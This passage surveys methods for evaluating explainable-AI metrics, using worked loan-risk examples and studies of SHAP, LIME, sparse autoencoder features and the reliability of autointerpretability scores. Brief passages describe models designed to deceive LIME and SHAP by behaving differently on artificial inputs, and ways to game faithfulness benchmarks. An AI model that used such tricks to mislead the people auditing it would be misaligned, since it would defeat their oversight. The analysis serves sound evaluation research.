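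Weights also matter less when components are positively correlated, because different weights then give similar rankings. Margot and Luta's three components are slightly negatively correlated across their regression tests, at −0.27 for predictivity and simplicity and −0.10 for the other two pairs. An algorithm that gains on one component therefore tends to lose a little on another, so the ranking depends more on the weights.

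Dawes could compare the three methods because the students later received ratings. He suggests that equal weights are useful even when nobody can measure the outcome, such as an applicant's long-term professional fulfilment, as long as people know which predictors matter and in which direction. But researchers can measure some outcomes of interpretability, including how well people predict a model's behaviour or find its errors. By his rule of thumb, fitting weights for three components would require results from 45 to 60 models or explanations. Eleven labels would require 165 to 220, but Lin and Chang's summary table has 24 works. Equal weights are a sensible starting point until those results exist, but researchers can't know whether they predict understanding without testing them against it.

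### A ranking that mostly survives

One recent study tests its weights more thoroughly than most. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose an index of how stable an explanation is when the data contain small errors, such as a rounded income. They make 20 copies of a case, add random noise of about 3% to its numerical features, and recalculate the SHAP values for each copy. Changes in the most influential features count most. The weight of each feature is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the second feature counts half as much as the first. The index is

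CIES = 1 − (average weighted change in the explanation / weighted size of the original explanation)

with a minimum of 0. For the refused applicant, the original SHAP values were 40 for income, 15 for debts and −5 for a steady job. Suppose one noisy copy gives 42, 14 and −9. The weights are 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, the weighted change is 2.1 and the weighted size is 26.8, so the index for this copy is 0.92. With equal weights it would be 0.88, because the large change in the least important feature would count for more.

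Văduva and colleagues compared five ways of weighting the features, including equal weights and a version that counts only the top five. They applied each to four types of model on three datasets about customers, borrowers and employees, with and without a correction for rare outcomes. Averaged over all the data, every weighting gave the same order of models: random forest, CatBoost, LightGBM, XGBoost. Within each combination of dataset and correction, the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.60 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.93.

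With four models and no ties, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.80. A correlation of 0.60 means that the first and second models swapped places and so did the third and fourth, so at least one pair of weighting schemes disagreed about which model was the most stable. Since any change of order lowers the correlation by at least 0.20, a mean of 0.93 implies that at most about a third of the comparisons involved a change.

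This is good evidence that the exact weights matter little for this index. It is much weaker evidence about weights on predictivity, stability and simplicity, because all five schemes measure the same property and differ only in which features they emphasise. Explanations that are stable for the top five features will often be stable for the rest too. Changing the stability formula had a larger effect. When Văduva and colleagues used a measure based on the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the data, CatBoost's score fell from 0.92 to 0.31, while the random forest's fell only from 0.93 to 0.84, and LightGBM and XGBoost swapped places.

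The study also does not show that its preferred weights are the right ones. Văduva and colleagues report that their index distinguishes between models better than equal weights do, based on significant differences in all 24 of their comparisons. Those tests show only that the two versions give different scores. The average gap between the most and least stable models is smaller with their weights (0.08) than with equal weights (0.13).

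### Checking values against experts

To show that a weight is right, and not merely harmless, researchers need to compare the score with something outside it. The OECD handbook recommends this for composite indicators in general. For example, an index of conditions for starting a business should be higher where more new businesses start. *AnomalyJev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for explanations, using expert ratings.

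Their program evaluates AI models that inspect photographs of products, say whether there is a defect, and describe its type and location. A small language model picks out these claims, and the program compares them with the known answers. It then gives each explanation a score for faithfulness, which here means the correctness of its claims about the product:

| Explanation | Faithfulness score |
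|---|---|
| Right verdict, no wrong details | 1 |
| Right verdict, one wrong detail | 0.5 |
| Right verdict, two wrong details | 0.25 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 |

Two experts rated 440 explanations for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.940 with the experts' average ratings. Wang and colleagues then tried other values for the first three rows.

| Values | Correlation with experts |
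|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.940 |
| 1, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.940 |
| 1, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.940 |
| 1, 0.25, 0 | 0.901 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.773 |

The first three sets give identical results because they all keep the same order, and a rank correlation depends only on order. The last two do worse because they give some explanations with the right verdict the same score as a wrong verdict. The experts' ratings therefore support treating two wrong details as worse than one, and a wrong verdict as worse still. The ratings can't establish whether the first wrong detail should lower the score by 0.5 or 0.25.

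The size of the penalty can still change which AI model comes first, because Wang and colleagues rank models by their average scores. Suppose model A always gives the right verdict but gets one detail wrong, while model B is completely right 60% of the time and otherwise gives the wrong verdict. With the original values, B leads 0.60 to 0.50. With the second set, A leads 0.67 to 0.60. The test of alternative values covered agreement on single explanations, so it would not reveal this reversal.

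Wang and colleagues also score completeness, giving 0.5 for the right verdict and 0.25 each for the right type and location. Changing the weights for type and location to 0.35 and 0.15 lowered the correlation with the experts only from 0.877 to 0.872, and the opposite change lowered it to 0.868. Leaving out location lowered it to 0.747, and leaving out type lowered it to 0.768. This fits Dawes's view that choosing the components matters more than weighting them. On a second set of photographs, however, the version without location did slightly better than the original (0.768 compared with 0.759).

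The experts were not an independent check on the values, because both are among the paper's authors and their instructions closely resemble the scoring rule. The instructions told them to give 5 for no errors, 3 if either the type or the location was wrong, 2 if both were wrong and 1 for a wrong verdict. Rescaled from 0 to 1, those ratings are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, exactly the values in the score. For completeness, the instructions gave the same rating to an explanation with only the right type as to one with only the right location, which favours equal weights. The high correlations are good evidence that the program reads explanations correctly, but weak evidence that its penalties reflect how much each error matters.

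Testing the penalties would require an outcome that matters to the people who use the explanations. For example, researchers could give factory inspectors explanations with different errors and record how often the inspectors repaired the right fault. Suppose the inspectors succeeded 90% of the time with a fully correct explanation, 80% with one wrong detail, 50% with two and 30% with a wrong verdict. Rescaling these results in the same way would give values of 1, 0.83, 0.33 and 0. Model A would then lead model B by 0.83 to 0.60.

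## Do computed measures agree with each other and with a known answer?

Well-chosen weights can't fix a score whose components don't measure what they are supposed to. Components that measure different properties, such as brevity and correctness, may reasonably disagree, since a short explanation can be wrong. Disagreement is more worrying when several measures of the same property, such as faithfulness, rank explanation methods differently. Researchers can check the measures by comparing them with one another or by testing them on cases where the right answer is known.

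### Testing faithfulness by removing features

Most measures of faithfulness rely on the idea that if a model really used the features in an explanation, its prediction should change when someone takes them away. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of programs that classify text, has two formulas based on this idea. In both, m(x) is the model's confidence in its prediction for the input *x*, and *r* is the part of the input that the explanation picks out:

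Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model became much less confident without those features. Low sufficiency is also good, because it means those features alone were enough for nearly the same prediction.

Suppose the bank's model calculates the risk of default in per cent from four features, with money in thousands of pounds:

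Risk = 104 − 2 × income + 5 × debts − years in job − years of credit history

The refused applicant earns 30, owes 8, and has eight years in the job and six years of credit history, so the risk is 70%. The average applicant earns 50, owes 5, and has three years in the job and six years of credit history, so the average risk is 20%. Explanation A lists income and debts as the features that mattered most, and explanation B lists debts and time in the job. To "remove" a feature, the bank replaces the applicant's value with the average.

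| Explanation | Risk without its features | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only its features | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: income and debts | 15% | 0.55 | 75% | −0.05 |
| B: debts and time in job | 60% | 0.10 | 30% | 0.40 |

A is better on both measures, as it should be, since low income is the main reason for the high risk.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't always agree. On film reviews, *ERASER* compares explanations based on gradients (how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly) with explanations based on attention (the weights a network gives to different words). Gradients did better on comprehensiveness, at 0.142 to 0.129, but worse on sufficiency, where lower is better, at 0.112 to 0.097. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, words picked at random had a better sufficiency score (0.005) than either attention (0.022) or gradients (0.031).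 *ERASER* does not claim that these are the best measures, and it calls how to measure faithfulness an open question.

### What to put in place of a removed feature

A model with four inputs needs a value for each, so removing an input means replacing its value. The bank used averages, but it could have used zeros, much as some researchers replace parts of a photograph with black. With zero income and zero debts, the applicant's risk rises to 90%, and explanation A's comprehensiveness falls from 0.55 to −0.20. With zero debts and no time in the job, the risk falls to 38%, and explanation B's comprehensiveness rises from 0.10 to 0.32. B now scores higher than A, although the model and both explanations are unchanged.

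Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found a similar reversal with real methods for producing saliency maps, which show how relevant each pixel of an image was to a network's decision. They changed up to 100 pixels in each of 10,000 small photographs, starting with the most relevant, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. A gradient-based method ranked first when they replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they used random colours.

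Neither replacement is clearly correct, because both can produce inputs unlike anything the model learned from. The bank has probably never had an applicant with no income, no debts and eight years in the same job. The model still calculates a risk for such a person, but the result may have little to do with how it treats real applicants. Tomsett and colleagues note that nobody can tell in advance which replacement will keep an image within the range a network has learned.

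One way around this is to remove the supposedly important pixels from all the training images, train a new network on them and measure how much accuracy it loses. The new network has at least learned from images with pixels missing. But retraining takes a lot of computing, the result describes a different network from the one the bank uses, and the test scores only a method as a whole, not the explanation in one applicant's letter.

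Unusual inputs also let developers manipulate the scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to improve comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing the model's ordinary predictions or explanations. Comprehensiveness is best when the model's confidence is 0 on any text with the highlighted words removed, and sufficiency is best when its confidence is 1 on any text containing only those words. Neither kind of text occurs in normal use, so a developer could change how the model behaves on them without users noticing.

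### Formulas for stability and complexity

Stability measures compare the explanations of similar cases. Naretto, Bodria and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, use the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the explanation for *x*, the double bars measure distance, and the maximum is over a set of similar cases x′. Suppose SHAP attributes 40 points of one applicant's risk to income and 15 to debts, while for a very similar applicant it attributes 37 to income and 19 to debts. The explanations are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points apart. If the applicants are 0.1 apart after their features are rescaled, the ratio is 50. A lower value means a steadier explanation, although Naretto and colleagues describe higher values as better.

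Similar inputs sometimes need different explanations. If a model refuses everyone who earns less than £45,000, applicants earning £44,900 and £45,100 should get different explanations.

For complexity, researchers often use entropy, which measures how evenly an explanation spreads importance over the features:

Complexity = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

where p(i) is feature *i*'s share of the total importance, ignoring plus and minus signs. For the refused applicant, SHAP gives 40 to income, 15 to debts, −5 to time in the job and 0 to credit history. The shares are therefore 0.67, 0.25, 0.08 and 0, and the complexity is 0.82. Spreading the importance equally over all four features would give 1.39. Giving it all to one feature would give 0, the simplest possible result, even if that feature was credit history, which had no part in raising this applicant's risk above the average.

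### Explanation methods often disagree

People who use explanation methods often find that the methods conflict. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said that two explanations disagree if they differ in their top features, the order of those features, or the direction of the features' effects. Nearly all thought that the numbers that different methods assign to features could not be compared.

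Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method's top three features are income, debts and time in the job, and another's are income, credit history and debts. Feature agreement is 2/3, because two features appear on both lists. Rank agreement is 1/3, because only income is in the same place. Sign agreement counts the shared features that push the prediction in the same direction, and signed rank agreement counts only those that are also in the same place. The other two measures compare how the methods order a set of features the user chooses.

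They then applied six explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the 11 most important words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored regions of a picture, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement also tended to increase with the number of features, and it was similar or greater when the model was a neural network rather than logistic regression.

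Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong, because they may measure different things. In the loan formula, £1,000 of extra debt raises the risk by 5 points and £1,000 of extra income lowers it by 2, so a gradient ranks debts first. SHAP ranks income first, because the applicant's income is much further below average than their debts are above it. Both rankings are correct, but a bank that wants to tell the applicant "the main reason" has to decide whether it means the factor with the largest effect per pound or the one that moved this applicant's risk furthest from the average.

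In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners conflicting explanations of a prediction about reoffending. Participants often chose a method because of its theory or publication date, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of practitioners resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. That figure seems to come from only 14 people who had met the problem in their own work, of whom seven used personal rules, five had no method, and two used measures such as faithfulness.

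*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This could reduce confusion for users, but two methods can agree on a wrong answer.

### Measures of the same property disagree too

Faithfulness measures can conflict as well. Naretto and colleagues used two measures to compare LIME and SHAP on three models of Adult, a dataset of census records. They defined "fidelity" as how often a simple model based on the explanation reproduces the black box's decisions, and "faithfulness" as the correlation between the importance of features and the effect of removing them.

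| Method | Fidelity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.61 to 0.88 | 0.36 to 0.44 |

For all three models, LIME ranks first on fidelity and SHAP ranks first on faithfulness. Averaging the two measures puts LIME first for one model and SHAP first for the other two. The difference is partly due to the tests themselves, since LIME fits a simple model to the black box, which is close to what this version of fidelity measures.

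Tomsett and colleagues examined such conflicts with methods that psychologists use to check the reliability of tests. They treated each photograph as a rater that ranks the explanation methods, and measured how well the raters agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

α is 1 if every photograph gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value for any measure was 0.48, when the methods included an edge detector. An edge detector draws the outlines in a picture without using the network, so it should be easy to rank last. Without the edge detector, the highest value was 0.37.

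The edge detector's results showed a problem with one of the measures. The researchers also tried changing the least relevant pixels first, which should make confidence fall slowly if a map is faithful. The edge detector scored best of all the methods on this measure because it treats large areas of plain colour as irrelevant, and changing those areas removes little information from a picture.

A third measure changed one pixel at a time and compared the effect with the pixel's relevance. Its correlation with the most-relevant-first measure ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for another method. Even two versions of the most-relevant-first measure that differed only in replacement colour correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

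These results come from one network and one set of photographs, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof only that such measures can be unreliable. Low agreement between photographs matters less to someone who wants the best method on average, because an average over 10,000 photographs can be precise, but it matters a great deal to a bank that wants to know whether one applicant's explanation is faithful. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses the same kind of check, on the grounds that a measure cannot be valid unless it is reliable.

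### Planting the right answer

Researchers can test validity more directly by building a model whose workings they know. For example, they could write a loan model that uses only income and debts, use LIME to explain its decisions, and count how often LIME identifies those two features. They can also test a faithfulness measure this way, by checking whether it gives the right explanation a higher score than a wrong one. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) report in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) showed several widely used measures fail this kind of test even on transparent models.

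Passing a test with a known answer is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models used are usually simple. Tomsett and colleagues first tried to create correct saliency maps using artificial images, but could do so only with very simple models, and they found that the results were a poor guide to more complex models and data. Methods like LIME fit a weighted sum, so they should do well when the model is a weighted sum, but that is little evidence of how they will do on a neural network.

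Knowing the model also doesn't settle what the correct explanation is. Some benchmarks for linear models treat the coefficients as the correct explanation. In the loan formula, credit history has a coefficient of −1, but its SHAP value for this applicant is 0 because the applicant's six years of history equals the average. A benchmark based on coefficients would count that as an error, even though SHAP worked as designed.

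Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, add that a model's coefficients are the same for every applicant, so a benchmark that uses them as the known answer rewards methods that give everyone the same explanation. Benchmarks that compare only the order and signs of features can also miss differences between models. If one model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 and another 0.5 and 0.3, the same explanation gets the same score for both, although the first feature matters relatively more in the first model.

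A planted answer can also differ from what the model learned. A network trained on artificial data in which income determines who repays may rely on something else, as the husky classifier relied on snow. A correct explanation of that network would then fail the test.

### An impossibility theorem for SHAP and similar methods

Some researchers prefer to judge methods by mathematical properties instead of test results. SHAP is complete, meaning that the features' shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is also linear in the sense that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods with these two properties can be useless for some of the questions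 people use them to answer.

Suppose a loan model uses only income and predicts an average risk of 20%. If it predicts a 60% risk for an applicant on £30,000, SHAP attributes the 40-point difference to income. This doesn't show how a pay rise would change the risk. At £31,000, one such model might predict 58%, while another might predict 62% before the risk falls steeply at higher incomes. If both models have the same average, SHAP gives income the same 40 points in each.

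The theorem extends this to models with many features. It has two main assumptions besides completeness and linearity:

- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
- The data that the method uses for comparison include some values outside the range that the user is asking about.

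Under these assumptions, for any share and any behaviour near the applicant, some model has both. Now suppose a user has a rule for guessing from the SHAP value whether more income would raise or lower the risk. Take the rule's chance of being right on the worst model of each kind. The two chances add up to at most 1, which is no better than the user could do by tossing a coin:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

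This result concerns the worst case, which may not arise in real models, since nobody designs them to defeat SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested neural networks trained in the usual way on eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. They used the explanations to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

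SHAP values can still be correct as shares of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, but it is a mistake to read them as advice about what to change. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, where SHAP and the other methods recover how the model behaves. A gradient is enough for very small changes.

For larger changes, a user can run the model many times. Suppose the bank wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. Bilodeau and colleagues' formula shows that *n* random trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92% after five trials, and never raise a false alarm. Checking combinations of ten features at once takes about 20,000 trials for a probability above 90%. The number of trials grows quickly with the number of features, but the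 user gets an answer to a definite question, which the bank could check without first agreeing on a general measure of faithfulness.

### Telling apart models that perform equally well

Two loan models can make almost the same decisions for different reasons. Researchers use the term "Rashomon set" for a group of models that perform about equally well. Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations should help people choose between such models, for instance by revealing that one relies on gender. A measure should therefore score explanations higher when they differ for models that work differently on real cases, and when they match for models that differ only on inputs that never occur.

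Their measure, AXE, uses no altered inputs and no list of correct answers. For each applicant, it works as follows:

1. Take the *n* features that the explanation ranks as most important.
2. Using only those features, find the *k* most similar applicants in the data.
3. Predict the model's decision for this applicant from its decisions for the similar ones.

The score is the share of applicants for whom the prediction is right. An explanation that gives debts as the main reason for a refusal counts as a success if the model also refused most people with similar debts.

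Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models that Slack and colleagues had designed to deceive LIME and SHAP. These models decide by race or gender for realistic cases but switch to a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations name the harmless feature. Rawal and colleagues wrote the true and false explanations themselves and checked which got the higher score for ten such models, using data on credit and crime.

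| Measure | What it measures | Models for which the true explanation won |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | How well the top feature predicts decisions on real data | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | Change in output after altering the top feature | 7 of 10 |
| PGU | Change in output after altering the other features | 3 of 10 |

For one credit model that favoured men, AXE scored the true explanation 0.99 and the false one 0.69. The two older measures failed because they depend on altered inputs, and these models behave differently on such inputs.

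The test suits AXE particularly well because a single feature determined every decision and AXE used only the top feature. Ordinary models are less clear-cut. AXE also measures how well a feature predicts the model's decisions, not whether the model uses it. The clerk who predicts refusals from age, when the model uses credit history, would score very well. Because AXE uses only a model's decisions on existing data, it cannot distinguish two models that make identical decisions for different reasons, which is the hardest case in a Rashomon set.

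### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer start from a similar idea, that a good description of a model should let someone predict what the model will do. Earlier researchers tested this with people, or by training a second program on the explanations. A capable program can infer things that the explanations don't contain, so Selbæk and Hammer wanted a procedure with almost nothing to train.

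For SHAP, they plot each feature's share of the prediction against the feature's value and average the points to get a curve. To predict the model's output for a new applicant, they read each feature's share off its curve and add up the shares. The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect match and falls below 0 if these predictions are worse than always predicting the average output.

Selbæk and Hammer compared four methods on 13 real datasets with four types of model. Two of the methods, partial dependence plots (PDP) and ALE, produce curves directly. The table also shows what happened when they used a program to rescale the curves to fit the model, and when they shuffled the values along each curve to make the explanation worthless.

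| Method | R² | R² after rescaling | R² after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.42 |
| ALE | 0.71 | 0.81 | −0.74 |
| PDP | 0.70 | 0.81 | −0.65 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.76 | −0.22 |

SHAP scores highest, but the gaps are much smaller after rescaling. LIME's curves evidently had most of the information but on the wrong scale. Selbæk and Hammer also made curves without any explanation method, by averaging the model's own predictions at each value of a feature. After rescaling, these scored 0.78, only about 0.04 below SHAP.

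The order also depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up PDP curves gives the best possible summary of a model among those that treat each feature separately. On five artificial datasets with independent features, PDP beat SHAP every time, but by only 0.005 on average. SHAP had the advantage when features were related, as real ones such as income and debts usually are. A published ranking of methods might therefore not hold for a bank with different data.

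The procedure adds up separate curves, so an explanation can't earn a higher score for showing how features work together, for instance that debts matter only for people on low incomes. The procedure also doesn't measure whether readers can follow an explanation, so one that spreads its information over forty features could score well even if nobody could follow it.

### Damaging an explanation on purpose

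The shuffled curves give researchers another kind of known answer, because they can be confident that damaging an explanation makes it worse even when they don't know how good it was. Selbæk and Hammer added increasing amounts of noise to explanations, or shuffled them, and checked whether six measures scored the original above the damaged version, which guessing would get right half the time.

| Measure | Property | Right after mild noise | Right after shuffling |
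|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | 94% | 100% |
| R² of the rebuilt model | Faithfulness | 93% | 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | Stability | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | Faithfulness | 76% | 35% |
| Sparseness | Simplicity | 37% | 29% |
| Complexity | Simplicity | 34% | 28% |

The new measure does about as well as faithfulness correlation, which replaces random groups of features with their averages and checks whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. But the two measures' rankings of the four explanation methods, for the same model and data, had an average correlation of only 0.45. Two measures that both detect a badly damaged explanation may still give different answers about which of several intact ones is best, and a bank usually has to choose among intact ones.

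Infidelity also tests how the model responds to small changes in the input, but it usually gave the shuffled explanation the better score. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because it mostly reflects the size of the effects, which shuffling preserves. Max-sensitivity did well, probably because damaged curves are more jagged, so small changes in the input change the explanation more, but it would miss a smooth, wrong explanation.

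The test may favour the new measure, since Selbæk and Hammer damaged the same curves that it uses. That wouldn't explain why complexity and sparseness did worse than chance. Noise tends to exaggerate the importance of a few features, and both measures give better scores when importance is concentrated. This is acceptable in measures of simplicity, which aren't meant to measure faithfulness, but it becomes a problem when a composite score adds the two. Damage that lowers the faithfulness score can raise the simplicity score, so the total may hardly change.

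## Can language models score the interpretability of features inside other models?

Researchers who study language models often use an autointerpretability score, which doesn't require human raters or points for attributes. One language model describes what makes a small part of another model active, and a language model then uses the description to predict when that part will be active in other text. More accurate predictions give a higher score. This is close to defining interpretability as a user's ability to predict a method's results, except that the user is a language model.

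### What a sparse autoencoder feature is

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into long lists of numbers called activations. Each list has 3,584 numbers in Gemma-2-9b, the open model that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used in *DECODE*. A single number can be hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the famous example of a unit in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

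A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate these things. It rewrites the list *x* as a longer list *h* in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds *x* from *h*. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard version:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the numbers in W and b to minimize the loss. The first part of the loss is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second part is the sum of the entries in *h*, weighted by λ, which pushes most of them to zero. Like LIME's formula, the loss trades accuracy against simplicity.

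Each entry in *h* is a feature, which here means a pattern inside a model rather than an input such as income in the loan model. The autoencoder for Gemma has 16,384 features, and typically fewer than 1% are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents a single concept. Kim and colleagues give as examples a feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that is active on misspellings such as "freind" and "adress".

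The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so somebody has to work out what each one represents. Autoencoders commonly have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, but researchers who inspect features by hand often get through only about a hundred.

### From a description to a score

Bills and colleagues introduced the automated procedure in 2023 for single units of a network, and others soon applied it to autoencoder features. It has four steps:

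1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, some texts in which the feature is strongly active, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
3. Give a language model, the scorer, the description and a set of texts, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

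There are three common ways to do the last two steps.

| Score | What the scorer has to do | How researchers calculate the score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how active the feature is on each token | Correlation between predicted and actual activation |
| Detection | Say which texts make the feature active | How well the answers separate active from inactive texts |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that make the feature active | How well the answers separate correct from incorrect markings |

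Simulation requires the most detailed answers but takes a lot of compute. Detection and fuzzing take less because they need only yes-or-no answers. Fuzzing also tests whether the description identifies the right words, not just the right kind of text.

Suppose the bank uses a language model to read customers' letters, and an explainer has described one of the model's features as "late or missed payments". The table shows a made-up detection test with ten texts.

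| Text | Is the feature active? | Scorer's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| She missed two payments last year | Yes | Yes |
| The rent is overdue | Yes | Yes |
| He fell behind on the mortgage | Yes | Yes |
| The account is in arrears | Yes | Yes |
| The library fined him for a late book | Yes | No |
| She paid the bill on time | No | Yes |
| The bank opens at nine | No | No |
| The train arrived late | No | No |
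| Boil the pasta for ten minutes | No | No |
| They scored in the final minute | No | No |

The scorer is right about eight of the ten texts, so the score is 0.8. Many studies report the area under a curve (AUC), which is the chance that an active text gets a higher prediction than an inactive one, counting ties as half. When the scorer answers only yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of active texts it finds (4/5) and the share of inactive texts it rejects (4/5), which is also 0.8. Random guessing would average 0.5.

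The score depends on the choice of texts. If the description were "money", the scorer would find all five active texts but wrongly include the paid bill and the bank's opening hours, so the description would also score 0.8. But researchers usually pick the inactive texts at random, and few random texts are about money. If two sentences about the weather replaced the bill and the bank, "late or missed payments" would score 0.9 and "money" would score 1.0, even though the first description is more precise.

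### The case for an automated score

The main advantage is scale. Researchers have used the procedure to describe and score millions of features, which would be impossible with human raters. It also doesn't require anyone to decide how many points a global explanation deserves. Unlike a count of the rules in a model, the score depends on how well the scorer can predict a feature's activity from its description. If the explainer describes a feature as "late payments" but the feature is active on the names of months, the scorer's predictions will be poor.

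The score still leaves a lot to judgement, which now goes into choosing the texts, the explainer, the scorer and the type of score. A low score is also ambiguous, as Kim and colleagues point out, because the explainer's description may have missed a clear pattern or the feature may have had no pattern to find.

### Reliability: the procedure affects the scores more than the autoencoder does

Researchers use autointerpretability scores to compare autoencoder designs. For that to work, the scores should depend more on the design than on incidental details of the procedure. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* on the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in most experiments. They used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score, purity, which measures how far strong activation is limited to texts that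 fit the description.

They changed one thing at a time: the text collection (four), the random draw of example texts (five), the explainer model (two) and the wording of the description (three paraphrases). For comparison, they also tested three autoencoder designs. The table shows the percentage of score variation due to each source, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
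|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 38, 39 | 60, 46 | 48, 29 | 24, 23 |
| Random draw of examples | 50, 47 | 20, 17 | 11, 8 | 63, 62 |
| Explainer | 5, 5 | 11, 9 | 11, 6 | 7, 9 |
| Wording of the description | 4, 5 | 8, 13 | 29, 57 | 7, 5 |
| Design of the autoencoder | 2, 3 | 1, 15 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The autoencoder's design accounted for 15% of the variation in one case and 3% or less in the others. So if two papers report different scores for different autoencoders, the difference may come from the text they used or from chance.

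These percentages partly reflect which conditions the researchers chose. The text ranged from web pages to computer code, whereas both explainers were small commercial models, so it is not surprising that the text mattered more. A feature may also behave differently in code and in prose, and if so, its score should change. But the scores were unstable even between two collections of general web text, which is harder to justify.

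The percentages for each score add up to about 100, so they seem to leave out the differences between features. Another measure, the intraclass correlation (ICC), includes them:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature keeps the same score under all conditions, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The table shows the results for Pythia when only the sampled examples or only the wording changed.

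| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depended on wording, but fuzzing scores did, even though the paraphrases were supposed to mean the same thing. The random draw was a problem for all four scores. For one feature, the five draws led to almost identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

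Some of this instability may be specific to the experiment. The average simulation score over all features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. The effects of random picks made separately for about 240 features should largely average out, so something else may have differed between the draws. If so, simulation could be more reliable than its ICC suggests.

Detection's average score was steady, at 0.61 to 0.63, but the features' scores were very close together. Their standard deviation within a draw was only 0.05 to 0.06, and a single wrong answer in a test with twenty texts changes a score by 0.05, so features can easily swap ranks. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as little as two random lists of ten from 250 features would, which is fewer than one shared feature on average.

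Averaging the scores from several draws would help. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test needs to be, gives the reliability of an average over *n* draws:

reliability = n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

Detection would need about 14 draws on Pythia to reach an ICC of 0.75, which counts as good, and about 40 on Apertus, where its ICC was only 0.07. That is feasible for a few hundred features but would take a lot of computation for hundreds of thousands. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers, at a minimum, repeat the scoring with different draws and publish a measure of stability. Their results cover only one scorer and one layer of each model, and they call their estimates of the variation approximate.

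### Validity: a predictable feature may tell us little about the model

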